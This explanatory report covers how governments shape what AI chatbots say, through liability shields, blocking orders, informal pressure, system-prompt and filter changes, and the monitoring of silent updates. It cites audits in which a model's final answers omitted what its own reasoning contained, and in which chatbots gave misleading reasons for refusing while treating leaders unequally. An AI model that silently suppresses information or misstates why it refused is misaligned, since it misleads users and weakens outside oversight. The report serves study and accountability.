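# State influence over what AI systems say: liability rules, urgent orders and informal pressure

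## Liability shields, orders and informal pressure: the basic terms

Governments can influence what an AI chatbot tells people without passing a law about chatbots. They can threaten a company's protection from lawsuits, order it to remove content, or pressure it through letters and private calls. Officials have done all of this to social networks for years. Most of the evidence and nearly all of the legal terms come from those cases, and some of the terms fit AI companies poorly.

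On March 10, 2026, the Indian cartoonist Satish Acharya said that the social network X had withheld two of his cartoons in India after the government directed it to. According to the Indian fact-checking site Alt News, the cartoons criticized India's diplomatic silence over events in West Asia.

In 2025 Andrew Bailey, then the attorney general of the US state of Missouri, objected to how four chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Meta AI and Microsoft Copilot) had responded to a request to rank the last five US presidents on antisemitism. He thought the answers unfair to Donald Trump, and his office called them deeply misleading. He wrote to the companies to ask whether they had trained the chatbots to distort history while advertising them as neutral. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* points out that his request for "all documents" about suppressing or down-ranking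 inputs could cover nearly everything the companies had written about training their models. To make the complaint go away, a company would have had to change how its model answers, because there was no post to hide.

In the Indian case, X acted as an intermediary, a service that carries or stores other people's content. Many countries give intermediaries a safe harbor, a legal rule that protects them from liability for what their users post. India's version, Section 79 of the Information Technology Act, is a conditional safe harbor, which a company loses if it fails to meet set duties, such as removing content after an official notice. This condition gives the state influence over what companies remove, because a company that fears liability for its users' posts has a reason to remove lawful posts too.

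India has already threatened a company's liability shield over a chatbot, though the issue was sexual images and not politics. The IT ministry sent X a notice on January 2, 2026, because users were making obscene pictures of women with Grok, the chatbot inside X. LiveLaw's *Union Govt Writes To X Corp Over Alleged Misuse Of 'Grok' AI* (2026) reports that the ministry told X to review how Grok handles prompts, outputs and guardrails, gave it 72 hours to report back, and warned that it could lose its Section 79 protection. It is less clear whether an AI provider (a company that makes an AI model or chatbot available to others) normally has such protection, since a chatbot's answers come from the company's own model. Britain's online-safety rules had a related gap in February 2026, when they covered only content that users share with one another. DW's *UK targets all AI chatbots after Grok uproar*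 (2026) described a government plan to extend them to every chatbot.

X received a blocking order about Acharya's cartoons. A blocking order is an official direction to remove content or make it unavailable, usually within one country. India issues these orders under Section 69A of the same act, on grounds such as national security and public order.

Bailey's letters are closer to informal pressure, also known as jawboning, in which officials try to change what a private company publishes or carries without using a formal legal power to order it. Volokh (2025), a free-speech scholar testifying to a US Senate committee, said that officials may try to persuade, with their office lending weight to the argument, or to coerce, by openly or implicitly threatening retaliation. US law generally allows persuasion and forbids coercion, but Volokh warned that it can be hard to tell whether a polite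 request carries an implied threat. Secrecy makes this harder. Calvert (2026), in *The JAWBONE Act*, contrasts statutes, which are public and which people can challenge in court, with pressure that officials apply in emails, phone calls and closed meetings. The Global Network Initiative's *Policy Brief on Government Interventions in AI*, from a coalition of companies, civil society groups, investors and academics, warns that governments can threaten regulation or withhold benefits to push AI providers into changing their models.

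*Government Influence on AI Chatbots is a Black Box. That Must Change* (Asare-Kyei, 2026) lists four things a government might want from a provider: users' prompts, the model's responses to them, the production or suppression of specific information, and the promotion or avoidance of particular opinions. Requests for prompts and responses are a surveillance matter, while suppressing information and steering opinions bear on neutrality.

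### Four places to change an answer

Hiding a post is a single act on a single object. A chatbot composes each answer afresh, so a company that wants a different answer has to change something upstream, and there are four places to do it. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, compare them by cost and depth as part of an argument that the tools for making models safe also work as tools for censorship. (They treat system prompts and filters as one stage.)

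| Where the change happens | How fast | Only in one country? | Can an outsider detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data: the text a model learns from | Slowest; needs a new model | Only with a separate model | Tests can show a gap, hardly ever its cause |
| Post-training: further training that shapes behavior | Faster, but needs another training run | Possible, at a cost for each version | Tests can catch a change if someone is running them |
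| System prompt: standing instructions placed before the user's question | Almost at once | Yes, easily | Seldom directly; providers often keep the text private |
| Output filter: a separate check on the answer | Almost at once for a word list, longer for a trained classifier | Yes, easily | Sometimes; an answer may vanish from the screen |

Filtering the training data is the most thorough way to keep a model from saying something. A provider can drop documents that contain certain words or come from certain sites, and can use a classifier (a small model that sorts text) to screen out something vaguer, such as a viewpoint. A model cannot reproduce information missing from its training data unless later training or the user's own text supplies it. But filtering requires training the model again from scratch, which only well-funded developers can afford.

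A state can also influence what AI systems say without contacting any provider. Ball and Hackemann cite research in which Western models censored their answers when users wrote in Simplified Chinese, and they attribute this to Chinese text already shaped by government censorship. If they are right, the effect can occur in any country where people write to these models in Simplified Chinese, and the developer may not know about it.

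Post-training adjusts a finished model, for instance by rewarding the answers that human raters prefer or by teaching the model to follow a written set of principles. China's internet regulator reportedly intervenes at this stage. It requires providers to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, plus 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model must decline, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Changes made in post-training persist, though further training or adversarial prompts can undo them. Tuning a version for each country is expensive, and Ball and Hackemann expect that some providers will be tempted to give everybody the strictest version, though they name no provider that has done so.

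Editing a system prompt takes little effort, so a company could act on an official's phone call the same afternoon. Grok shows that this method is fast but clumsy. Its political tone shifted quickly in 2025, apparently because its developer, xAI, had rewritten the prompt, and an instruction to be more "politically incorrect" set off antisemitic answers and praise of Hitler. Those edits reflected the wishes of xAI's owner, Elon Musk, rather than a government's, but a company could carry out a government's wishes in the same way. A provider can also use different prompts in different countries, and national versions already exist. In *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), OpenAI describes a pilot of ChatGPT for students in Estonia and promises that when the law requires it to omit something, it will tell the user in the response itself.

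An output filter blocks or replaces what a model produces without changing the model itself. Financial Times journalists watched the Chinese model Yi-large write an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then saw a refusal replace it. Output limits are also easy to vary by location. In January 2026, PBS reported, X blocked Grok from undressing people in images, but only in places where that is illegal.

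### What outsiders can detect

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a silent update as any change that materially affects what users see and that the provider does not disclose. Editing a filter counts even if the underlying model stays the same. The paper examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. All nine label their model versions, but none published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model now answering is the one in the company's safety reports. The labels can also mislead. Starting in May 2024, the Chinese developer DeepSeek used the name deepseek-chat for several successive versions of its model.

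Statistical monitoring does better. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), researchers queried 189 model endpoints (addresses that software uses to call a model) every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities each model gave for a single next word or word fragment. A shift in these probabilities suggests that something has changed. The researchers found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models whose weights anyone can download. When they asked some of the providers about the changes, Lambda and Nebius AI replied that they could not share details. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a test that needs only the model's text output and costs a thirtieth as much as the next best method of that kind, so routine monitoring is becoming affordable.

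Monitoring of this sort can show that a model changed but not why, and unrelated test prompts would probably miss a filter that affects only answers about one president. Detecting such a filter requires asking political questions, and even then omissions are harder to spot than refusals. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), an audit of DeepSeek, found few outright refusals but a good deal of omission. The model's final answers departed from the reasoning it had written beforehand, especially on politically sensitive prompts. A user who read only the answers would have seen little sign of this.

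The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, warns that a chatbot's explanation for a refusal is an unreliable account of what caused it. In the Board's test of ten commercial models, *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), some models declined to criticize Xi Jinping or the Saudi crown prince and cited a general policy against criticizing named leaders. The same models then wrote the requested flyers against Donald Trump and King Charles III.

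Remedies and statistics both require an identifiable item. Acharya could name two cartoons. When X withholds a whole account, visitors from India see the notice "Account withheld in IN in response to a legal demand" (South First, 2026). The fact-checker Mohammed Zubair described an email from X about the government's order against him in a post quoted in The Siasat Daily's *Factchecker Mohammed Zubair's Ramnavami posts blocked in India*. In these cases there is an item, an author with a grievance, and a platform that can count the order. The record is often thin, because India keeps its orders confidential and, according to Verfassungsblog's *Blocked Without Explanation* (2026), affected users have received automated messages that give no reasons. When a company changes a model, by contrast, there may be no author whose words disappeared and no item, because nobody wrote the answer that the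 old version would have given. The user gets a blander reply and has nothing to compare it with.

One Turkish case involved both kinds of change. In July 2025 an Ankara court blocked some of Grok's output on the grounds that it insulted the republic's founder, the president and religious values. Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025) puts the number at about 50 posts. The authorities could identify them only because Grok had replied publicly on X rather than in private chats. A statement from Grok's account mentioned removing posts and also the company's ability to update the model. An update would be much harder to see than the removal of posts. India's notice over sexual images also led to both kinds of change. X blocked about 3,500 items and deleted more than 600 accounts, Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk's X 'Admits' Mistake Over Grok Obscenity* (2026)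 reported. It also committed to prevent such images in future, and the effect of that commitment can't be counted.

### Model neutrality

Model neutrality here means treating similar requests the same way, whichever government, leader or party they concern. A model that will write a protest flyer against one head of state should also write one against another. The usual measure is the refusal rate, the share of requests of a given kind that a model refuses.

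The definition distinguishes unequal treatment from a uniform reluctance to take political positions. The Oversight Board found that models refused 34% of requests for flyers and poems criticizing governments that restrict speech, compared with 14% for governments that permit it, which is unequal treatment. The models also often refused to say whether people should support or protest against a government, but at rates that did not differ significantly between the two groups. That looks more like uniform reluctance, which is neutral in the sense used here. However, when the models did offer opinions, they were more likely to advise against protesting in the restrictive countries, so similar refusal rates alone do not establish neutrality.

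Neither behavior is enough to establish its cause. Skewed training data can produce unequal treatment with no official involved, and pressure from one government could lead a nervous company to adopt a uniform refusal.

Scholars dispute the definition of neutrality. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, define it as not favoring some political viewpoints over others and argue that no system can fully achieve it. Even silence takes a side, they say, because it favors whoever is already stronger. On that view, a chatbot that refuses all political requests helps incumbents everywhere. They propose approximations instead, including presenting every reasonable viewpoint and refusing to answer, though they warn that refusal makes a system biased if it refuses only one side's requests. The approximation closest to the definition used here is "uniform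 neutrality," which they write as M(x|K) ≈ M(x|L). This means the system M should give about the same response to an input x under two different sets of accompanying data, K and L. Their formula holds the request fixed, while a test for equal treatment of governments changes the government's name in the request.

People can also disagree about which requests are alike. The models in the Oversight Board's test that advised against protest often cited the danger to the protester, and a developer could argue that this showed concern for the user rather than favor toward the regime. Bailey's complaint relies on another definition of bias, in which an answer is biased if it ranks a particular president too low. Under the equal-treatment standard, a low rank alone doesn't prove bias, since one president has to come last. A critic would need to show that the model applied different criteria to that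 president than to the other four.

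## Do AI providers have a liability shield that a state can withdraw?

When India's IT ministry wrote to X about Grok, it threatened the company with the loss of its liability protection under Section 79. Such a threat works only against a company that has this protection. Social networks have some form of it in India, the United States and the European Union. AI providers probably lack it for text their own models write, though the rulings so far are early ones from lower courts. People disagree about whether lacking it makes AI providers more or less exposed to government pressure.

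### Why companies drop lawful speech

Legal scholars use the term collateral censorship for cases where the state makes one private party, A, liable for the words of another, B, and A has the power to silence B. Jack Balkin, a constitutional scholar at Yale, explained in *Free Speech and Hostile Environments* (1999) that A will silence B too often, because A is penalized if B's words are unlawful and gains little if they are lawful. Seth Kreimer's *Censorship by Proxy* (2006) explained why governments find this useful. When the speaker is abroad, anonymous or stubborn, officials can press the weakest link between speaker and audience, often a company that doesn't care much about the message. Balkin was writing about employers and Kreimer about internet companies, not chatbots.

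The incentive to withhold lawful answers can be strong. Suppose, for illustration, that an answer earns the provider $1,000 and carries a 1% chance of a $1 million penalty. The expected loss is 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000, ten times the income, so the provider drops the answer even though it is probably lawful. It will publish only answers that it thinks have at most a 0.1% chance of a penalty ($1,000 / $1,000,000). Even if the answer is worth $50,000 to readers, the provider will drop it, because it doesn't collect that money.

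A company could check each answer first. Suppose a review costs $300.

| Choice | Average income | Average penalty | Review cost | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish without checking | $1,000 | $10,000 | $0 | −$9,000 |
| Review thoroughly and catch every unlawful answer | $990 | $0 | $300 | +$690 |
| Review in a hurry and miss half of the unlawful ones | $995 | $5,000 | $300 | −$4,305 |
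| Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Thorough review keeps the lawful answers available, but it is worthwhile for the company only if it costs less than $990, and a legal opinion on another country's insult law can easily cost more. A short deadline, such as the few hours India now allows for some removals, puts the company in the third row of the table. With these numbers, a $300 review has to catch about 93% of the unlawful answers to be a better choice than refusing everything.

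Officials can also change this calculation without issuing an order. If the company estimates the risk at 0.05%, the expected loss is $500 and it keeps the answer up. If a hostile letter raises its estimate to 0.2%, the expected loss rises to $2,000 and the company removes it. A conditional safe harbor increases the pressure further. If a social network could also lose its protection for other posts by defying one notice, the potential penalty is much larger than any liability from that one post.

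The example changes in two ways when the company runs a chatbot. First, a single answer earns almost nothing, so the $1,000 is better read as the income from a whole type of request, such as a year of questions about one minister. The company decides whether to answer that type of request, and one filter rule can block answers to questions nobody has asked yet. Second, there is no longer a B. Strictly defined, collateral censorship involves somebody else's words, and a chatbot's words may legally be the company's own. But Balkin's A was too cautious because it had little stake in what it was suppressing, and a company whose model writes millions of answers a day has little stake in most of them, whereas a newspaper at least has a reporter who believes in the story.

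### The United States: a strong shield that may not reach chatbots

The central sentence of Section 230 of the 1996 Communications Decency Act, which Reason prints in full, forbids treating the provider or user of an "interactive computer service" as "the publisher or speaker" of information that comes from "another information content provider." A person libeled by a Facebook user can sue the user but not Meta. The protection has exceptions, including federal criminal law and intellectual property, but it doesn't depend on obeying officials. An Indian ministry can threaten X's safe harbor in a notice, whereas a US official would have to persuade Congress to change the statute.

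For chatbots, the important word in Section 230 is "another," because the immunity covers only information that someone else provided. The statute defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information" online. A company that helps create a statement is therefore one of its providers and has no immunity for it. The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, uses a "material contribution" test to decide whether a company's involvement makes it a provider. *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (2026) explains that a company meets this test by adding something significant to what makes the content unlawful. Writing the false promise in a fraudulent ad would count, but choosing the ad's font wouldn't.

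Chris Cox and Ron Wyden, who wrote Section 230, both said in 2023 that they opposed extending it to AI chatbots, according to Brown Political Review's *Section 230 is not fit for AI*. Courts interpret the text Congress passed, so what its drafters said 27 years later doesn't bind them. A congressional report from the same year said only that courts had not yet decided the question.

The decisions since then concern AI tools inside social networks, not standalone chatbots. In Ryan v. X Corp. (December 2024), a federal court in northern California held that X kept its immunity when it used AI to moderate content. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), a law firm's guide for platforms, contrasts that case with two from the same court that went the other way on AI used to build advertisements. In the earlier one, Forrest v. Meta (2024), scammers used the face of the Australian mining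 magnate Andrew Forrest to sell fraudulent cryptocurrency investments. Judge P. Casey Pitts refused to dismiss the suit because Meta's part in optimizing and generating the ads raised factual questions. The parties are now exchanging evidence.

The ruling in Bouck v. Meta (March 2026) went into more detail. The plaintiffs had lost money on a Chinese penny stock after seeing ads for investment groups that used the faces of well-known finance figures. They alleged that the scammers had used Advantage+ Creative, a Meta tool that rewrites an advertiser's text and images with generative AI. Judge Richard Seeborg relied on an experiment by a Reuters journalist, who asked the tool for an ad offering 10% weekly returns. The tool returned that line and added others, including a promise of steady weekly income from a "proven system." Seeborg concluded that Meta had plausibly created some of the fraudulent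 statements itself, and he rejected its defense that the tool was neutral.

On the same day, in Suddeth v. Meta, he dismissed a suit over a very similar scam. Those plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had spread the ads, and Seeborg held that Section 230 protects the distribution of other people's words. Together, the two rulings draw a fairly clear line between spreading a statement and writing one, and a chatbot mostly writes. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, interprets Bouck to mean that anything new a model produces falls outside the immunity, while text it copies word for word from a user or a source may stay inside.

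Bouck is weak authority, however. Seeborg decided only whether the allegations, if true, would defeat the immunity, and other judges don't have to follow him. In June he dismissed the case. Because the plaintiffs had argued that Meta made the false statements, their case amounted to a securities-fraud claim, and federal law bars suits of that kind under state law. Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told American Banker (*Scam ads used a BofA exec. Now Meta faces the fallout*) that he regards both Forrest and Bouck as outliers.

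There is a serious argument for immunity. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers at the firm Katten, point out that generated text depends on what the user asks for and that the tool works the same way for honest and criminal users. On this view, the scammer is the author and the AI is only a tool. That fits an ad tool better than a chatbot that invents a criminal record for a real person when the user only asked who he was. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* considers a related defense, that chatbots merely "remix" what others have written, and argues that it should fail when the plaintiff can prove that the falsehood did not exist before the chatbot produced it.

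No court appears to have applied Section 230 to text that a chatbot composed. Fortune reported in October 2025 that no ruling had addressed whether the statute covers AI-generated content, and in August 2026 Crowell & Moring wrote that courts had yet to consider its application to tools that transform or summarize content. AI companies have won and lost cases on other grounds. OpenAI defeated a defamation claim in Georgia in May 2025 under ordinary libel law. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the court found that ChatGPT's warnings meant no reasonable reader would have taken the output as fact.

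Google also did not raise Section 230 when it asked a Delaware court to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC*. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, alleges that Google's chatbots invented sexual assault accusations and a criminal record for him. Google argued that he had not shown that he suffered damages, that anyone else received the statements, or that Google acted with "actual malice," meaning that it knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were. The judge rejected all three arguments and noted in a footnote that Google was assuming, for this motion only, that an AI output can be defamatory (Adams, 2026). Google may raise Section 230 later, but a company confident of its immunity would normally start with it, because immunity can end a case before the expensive stages.

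Even that advantage has shrunk. In August 2026 a Ninth Circuit panel held in California v. Meta that a company denied Section 230 immunity cannot immediately appeal the denial. In *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, Cope (2026) expects online services to fight long and costly lawsuits that an early appeal might have ended. Cope was writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that defends the statute. The ruling concerned a social network, but an AI provider sued in the same courts would face the same rule and would have to pay for lawyers even in a case it would eventually win.

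### India: a judge and a ministry take different views

In May 2026 the Calcutta High Court considered whether ChatGPT is an intermediary under India's Information Technology Act. IndiaMART, a large online marketplace for businesses, had complained that ChatGPT withheld links to its site while linking to competitors. OpenAI said this was because IndiaMART appears on the US trade representative's 2024 list of "notorious markets" for counterfeiting and piracy. IndiaMART replied that the list has no legal force in India and that ChatGPT still linked to other sites on it, such as Taobao and Shopee. Bar and Bench's *Strong case* reported that the court saw a "strong" case for IndiaMART at a first hearing in December 2025. Five months later Justice Ravi Krishan Kapur refused to order OpenAI to show the links.

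IndiaMART wanted ChatGPT to count as an intermediary, because India's rules require intermediaries not to discriminate among users. OpenAI argued that it was an originator, the IT Act's term for someone who sends or generates an electronic message. According to *ChatGPT Is 'Originator', Not 'Intermediary' Under IT Act* (Sourav, 2026), the company said at the hearing that ChatGPT writes its own responses and does not merely host or pass on what others have written. The act's definition of an originator excludes intermediaries, so OpenAI was giving up a claim to the safe harbor to avoid the duties that come with it.

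Kapur provisionally agreed. He reasoned that a search engine, like a directory, points to existing pages, while a language model produces something new, which makes ChatGPT "an active participant rather than a mere intermediary." He considered the argument that a chatbot writes nothing until a user supplies the request and the intention, but found it insufficient. JSA's *ChatGPT is not an Intermediary says Calcutta High Court* (2026), a law firm's note on the order, notes that he left the final answer for trial, after technical experts have testified. Kapur also held that IndiaMART would have lost even if ChatGPT were an intermediary, since no law obliges one private company to promote another's business.

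In this case, a list compiled by one government changed what a chatbot showed users in another country, though the case discloses no order from either government. Kapur treated OpenAI's reliance on the list as an internal business decision that a court could not review, so the company that disappeared from the answers had no remedy at this stage.

The Indian government has acted as if AI providers are intermediaries. In March 2024 the IT ministry addressed an advisory on AI models to "intermediaries" and platforms, citing their duties under the intermediary rules. Its January 2026 notice to X about Grok relied on the same rules. Kapur said that Parliament should create a distinct form of liability for AI platforms rather than leave the matter to government advisories.

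If Kapur is right, the threat to withdraw Section 79 protection should have little effect on OpenAI, which would have no such protection for ChatGPT's answers. The threat would still matter to X, because Grok posts its replies on a social network that also carries the posts of millions of users, and X needs the safe harbor for those. Google, with YouTube, and Meta, with Facebook and Instagram, are in the same position. So an Indian official who wants to change a chatbot's answers has more leverage over a provider that also owns a social network, even if the law treats its chatbot the same way as ChatGPT.

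### The European Union and China

The EU's Digital Services Act also has a conditional safe harbor. Under Article 6, a hosting service is not liable for illegal information that it stores at a user's request, as long as it doesn't know about the illegality or acts quickly once it does. A notice can give the service that knowledge, so a company that ignores one risks losing its exemption for that item. The exemption covers only what users supply, and the act's preamble expressly excludes information that comes from the service itself. Text that a user pastes into ChatGPT might therefore qualify, but it is much harder to argue that ChatGPT's reply does.

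Article 9 sets conditions for official orders to act against illegal content. The power to issue these orders has to come from other EU or national law. The authority has to give reasons, cite its legal basis, identify the content precisely and explain how to appeal, and the company has to report whether and how it complied. These conditions protect intermediaries and their users. If a chatbot's answers don't count as an intermediary service, an order about them might not have to meet the conditions, so a provider without the liability shield could also lose some procedural protection.

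The EU's Digital Services Act does partly cover ChatGPT. OpenAI reported about 120 million average monthly users in the EU for ChatGPT's search feature in the six months to September 2025, far above the 45 million at which the European Commission can designate a very large online search engine. A designated service must assess and reduce risks, including risks to elections and public debate, or face fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. The Commission could influence political answers through those duties without treating any one answer as illegal, though designation does not turn the answers into user content.

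In June 2026 the Regional Court in Munich issued a temporary injunction over Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, which had falsely linked two publishers to scams and subscription traps. According to an account quoted by Techdirt, the court held Google directly responsible because the summary was its own content and made connections that appeared in none of the linked pages. Google said it would appeal. The ruling protects people from false accusations and does not concern government pressure. If it stands, a search company will be treated as the author of its AI summaries rather than as an intermediary, its role for the links below them.

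China never granted AI providers a liability shield, so it has none to withdraw. Under Article 9 of its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, a provider bears the responsibility of a producer of online content. Other articles bar generated content that incites the subversion of state power or damages the country's image, and require a security assessment of services that can influence public opinion. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, correct the problem by measures such as further training of the model, and report to the authorities. The duty to retrain goes beyond anything in Section 230, Section 79 or the Digital Services Act's hosting rules, which deal with individual items of content. The state doesn't need the threat of withdrawing a shield to influence providers, because it can keep a service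 off the market and penalize the company directly.

### Whether a missing shield makes pressure easier

One argument is that a state can easily pressure a provider that has no safe harbor, because any answer may expose the provider to legal action. The best evidence that liability can change what an AI system produces comes from Minnesota, which banned AI "nudification," the making of fake sexual images of real people, with civil penalties of up to $500,000 per violation. xAI believed the law was unconstitutional and sued to stop it, but *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the company still changed Grok in the state once the law took effect. A federal judge refused to suspend the law on September 4, 2026, but an appeals court has since put it on hold, according to CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban*. This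 was a public law about sexual images, though, and a company might resist more if a state targeted political answers, or less if the demand were private.

Private lawsuits can push in the same direction. Before he sued Google, Starbuck, a political activist, sued Meta for defamation over a chatbot's false claim that he took part in the January 6, 2021 attack on the US Capitol. Meta had no immunity to plead. It settled in August 2025 and took him on as an adviser on political bias in its AI. No official was involved, and the original complaint was about a plain falsehood, but the settlement gave an activist a say in how Meta's model treats politics.

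A company that loses a safe harbor answers for its chatbot's statements under whatever law already applies, so not every answer is actionable. In the United States, a politician who sues for defamation has to prove actual malice, and an unflattering opinion of a president is not defamatory. Bailey's complaint about the ranking of presidents could not have succeeded as a libel suit, which may be why he framed it as consumer deception. In Turkey, by contrast, the Ankara court that blocked some of Grok's output cited insults to the president. Where criticizing a leader is an offense, a company that counts as the author of its chatbot's words can itself be charged. Lacking a safe harbor therefore adds the most risk in countries whose governments tolerate criticism least, and much less elsewhere.

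The contrary argument, which has some merit, is that a provider without a safe harbor is harder to pressure, because no notice can take away a protection it never had. Under India's Section 79, an official's notice works as a threat, but a much weaker one against a company that is not an intermediary. Section 69A likewise lets the government order government agencies and intermediaries to block content. If ChatGPT is an originator, OpenAI could argue that the government cannot send it such an order over an answer.

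The government could respond by ordering internet providers, which are certainly intermediaries, to block the whole service. A social network that refuses to hide a cartoon risks liability over the cartoon and perhaps over more, but a chatbot company that refused to change its answers about a minister would risk losing every customer in the country, so it may well prefer to edit a system prompt.

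Notices can also matter to a company with no shield, because they bear on fault. A company that keeps publishing a claim after a warning will find it harder to deny that it knew the claim was false or was reckless. Starbuck's complaint relies on this. He tagged Google executives on X in 2023 and 2024, exchanged emails with an employee, and wrote to the company's legal department in the summer of 2025, and he lists 22 false outputs that followed those letters. An official could send the same kind of letter about a claim he calls false. The company would then have to work out whether he is right, and would face the review costs and deadlines in the table.

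Nobody seems to have compared how companies with and without a safe harbor respond to similar government demands, so the choice between the two arguments rests on reasoning from a few cases. Those cases suggest that a conditional safe harbor gives officials an easy way to get particular items removed. Without one, a chatbot company faces each country's ordinary law and the threat of losing the market, and it cannot shift responsibility for the words to anyone else.

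### Is AI output protected speech?

The contrary argument also holds that a provider can defend its model's output as its own speech. A social network that hides a user's post at an official's request may not care enough to litigate, but a company defending its own words has a constitutional claim in its own name. In the United States, that claim would rest on the First Amendment, which limits government interference with speech, and it would work only if courts accept that a chatbot's output is speech.

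The best-known case testing whether AI providers have a liability shield ended without resolving the question. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies and Google, which argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words. Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the case in May 2025. Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit* (2025) quotes her as writing that the companies "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM" (large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot) are speech.

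Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* describes the decision as a "punt," in which the judge let most of the claims go ahead and declined to say whether the output is speech. Some coverage overstated this as a ruling that chatbots have no free-speech rights. The companies had failed to persuade her at an early stage and could have tried again with more evidence, but they settled in 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the question.

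Other cases are raising the free-speech question again. OpenAI has invoked the First Amendment against a widow who says that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the attack that killed her husband at Florida State University. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports her objection. xAI called Minnesota's AI nudification law a "content-based ban on free speech." MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026) reports that the judge refused to suspend the law because xAI had not shown immediate, irreparable harm, and did not rule on the free-speech question. The Munich court did rule on it, under German law. It held that a person's opinions may have free-speech protection but that an AI Overview, as the product of an algorithm, does not, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

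Those who deny protection argue first that there is no human speaker. Nobody at Character Technologies chose or knew of the words that the chatbot sent to Setzer. Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised a similar doubt about social networks in Moody v. NetChoice, a 2024 Supreme Court case on state laws that restricted content moderation. She wrote in a separate opinion that an algorithm may count as expression when it carries out a person's editorial choice, but that the answer is less clear when an AI tool makes the judgment itself. A North Carolina court relied on her opinion in August 2025 when it held that TikTok's feed follows users' preferences and conveys no message from its programmers. Eric Goldman objected in *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions*, on his blog, that the court had misunderstood how algorithms work.

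Defenders of First Amendment protection for AI output make two arguments. The first is that a company makes editorial decisions when it writes principles for its model, trains the model to follow them and rewards some political answers over others, even though it doesn't write each sentence. A government order to make the model kinder to the president would override those decisions. The second comes from Volokh, Lemley and Henderson, who argue in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023) that the First Amendment also protects people's right to receive information and to use tools in composing their own speech. On this view, a ban on chatbots criticizing the president would violate users' rights even if the chatbot and its maker had none.

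The second argument seems stronger for the political cases. It explains why a state may not forbid a chatbot to discuss a scandal, without requiring anyone to believe that a company meant every word its model produced. It also allows suits like Garcia's, since even fully protected human speech can create liability when it defames someone or helps with a crime. Bhardwaj, in the opinion article *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots* (2026), argues that courts should hold the companies accountable for harm their chatbots do. A court could agree and still strike down an order about political answers.

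A company that claims its chatbot's output as its own speech weakens its claim to immunity under Section 230, which protects it only for other people's words. The federal appeals court for the Third Circuit reasoned this way in Anderson v. TikTok (2024), a suit over a video of a dangerous "challenge" that TikTok had recommended to a child. If a feed is the platform's own expression, as the Supreme Court had suggested in Moody, then it is not information from "another" provider and the immunity does not apply. Crowell & Moring warns in its guide that generative AI features may be at risk for the same reason. Lawyers for AI providers and platforms have sometimes tried to keep both defenses, but for a chatbot's answers they will probably have to rely on the First Amendment.

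That defense would have been useful to the four companies that received Bailey's letters. He could not lawfully have punished them for the ranking of presidents if it was their speech, or speech that their users had a right to receive, but he would have had more room to regulate it if it was merely the output of a product. No American appeals court has yet decided which it is.

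## India's urgent blocking orders and the court challenge to them

In India the argument over official influence is mainly about which officials may tell a company to take something down and what they must do first. Section 69A of the Information Technology Act lets the central government block content on listed grounds, through a process that involves a committee. Section 79(3)(b) sets a condition of the safe harbor, but ministries and police forces across India now use it much as if it were a blocking power. Parliament wrote both sections for companies that carry other people's content. Apart from the notice to X about Grok, the known cases concern posts, accounts and channels, so applying the sections to chatbots takes some inference.

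### Section 69A, the blocking power

Section 69A lets the central government order an intermediary to block public access to online information on six grounds: India's sovereignty and integrity, its defense, the security of the state, friendly relations with other countries, public order, and preventing incitement to serious offenses connected with any of these. The government must record its reasons in writing. An intermediary that disobeys commits a crime punishable by up to seven years in prison.

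The Blocking Rules of 2009 set out the ordinary procedure:

1. A ministry, state government or other agency sends a request to a designated officer in the IT ministry.
2. The officer tries to identify the person or intermediary behind the content and gives at least 48 hours' notice of a hearing.
3. A committee of officials from the IT, law, home and information ministries and the national cybersecurity agency examines the request and makes a recommendation.
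4. The IT ministry's top civil servant, the secretary, approves or rejects the block, and the officer sends any order to the platform.

Rule 9 covers emergencies that allow no delay. The designated officer takes the request directly to the secretary, who can order the block immediately, giving written reasons but without hearing anybody. The officer must bring the case before the committee within 48 hours. If the secretary then decides against the block, the ministry must lift it.

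These safeguards are weaker than they look, because the author of a post may never get to use them. Step 2 refers to the person *or* the intermediary, so the ministry can satisfy the wording by writing only to the platform. Rule 16 requires strict confidentiality about requests and the action taken on them. A separate review committee of senior civil servants meets at least every two months and can reverse a block, but an author without a copy of the order has little to present to it. As The Wire (2026), an Indian news site, points out, neither of India's two routes provides for independent review, so getting one requires going to court.

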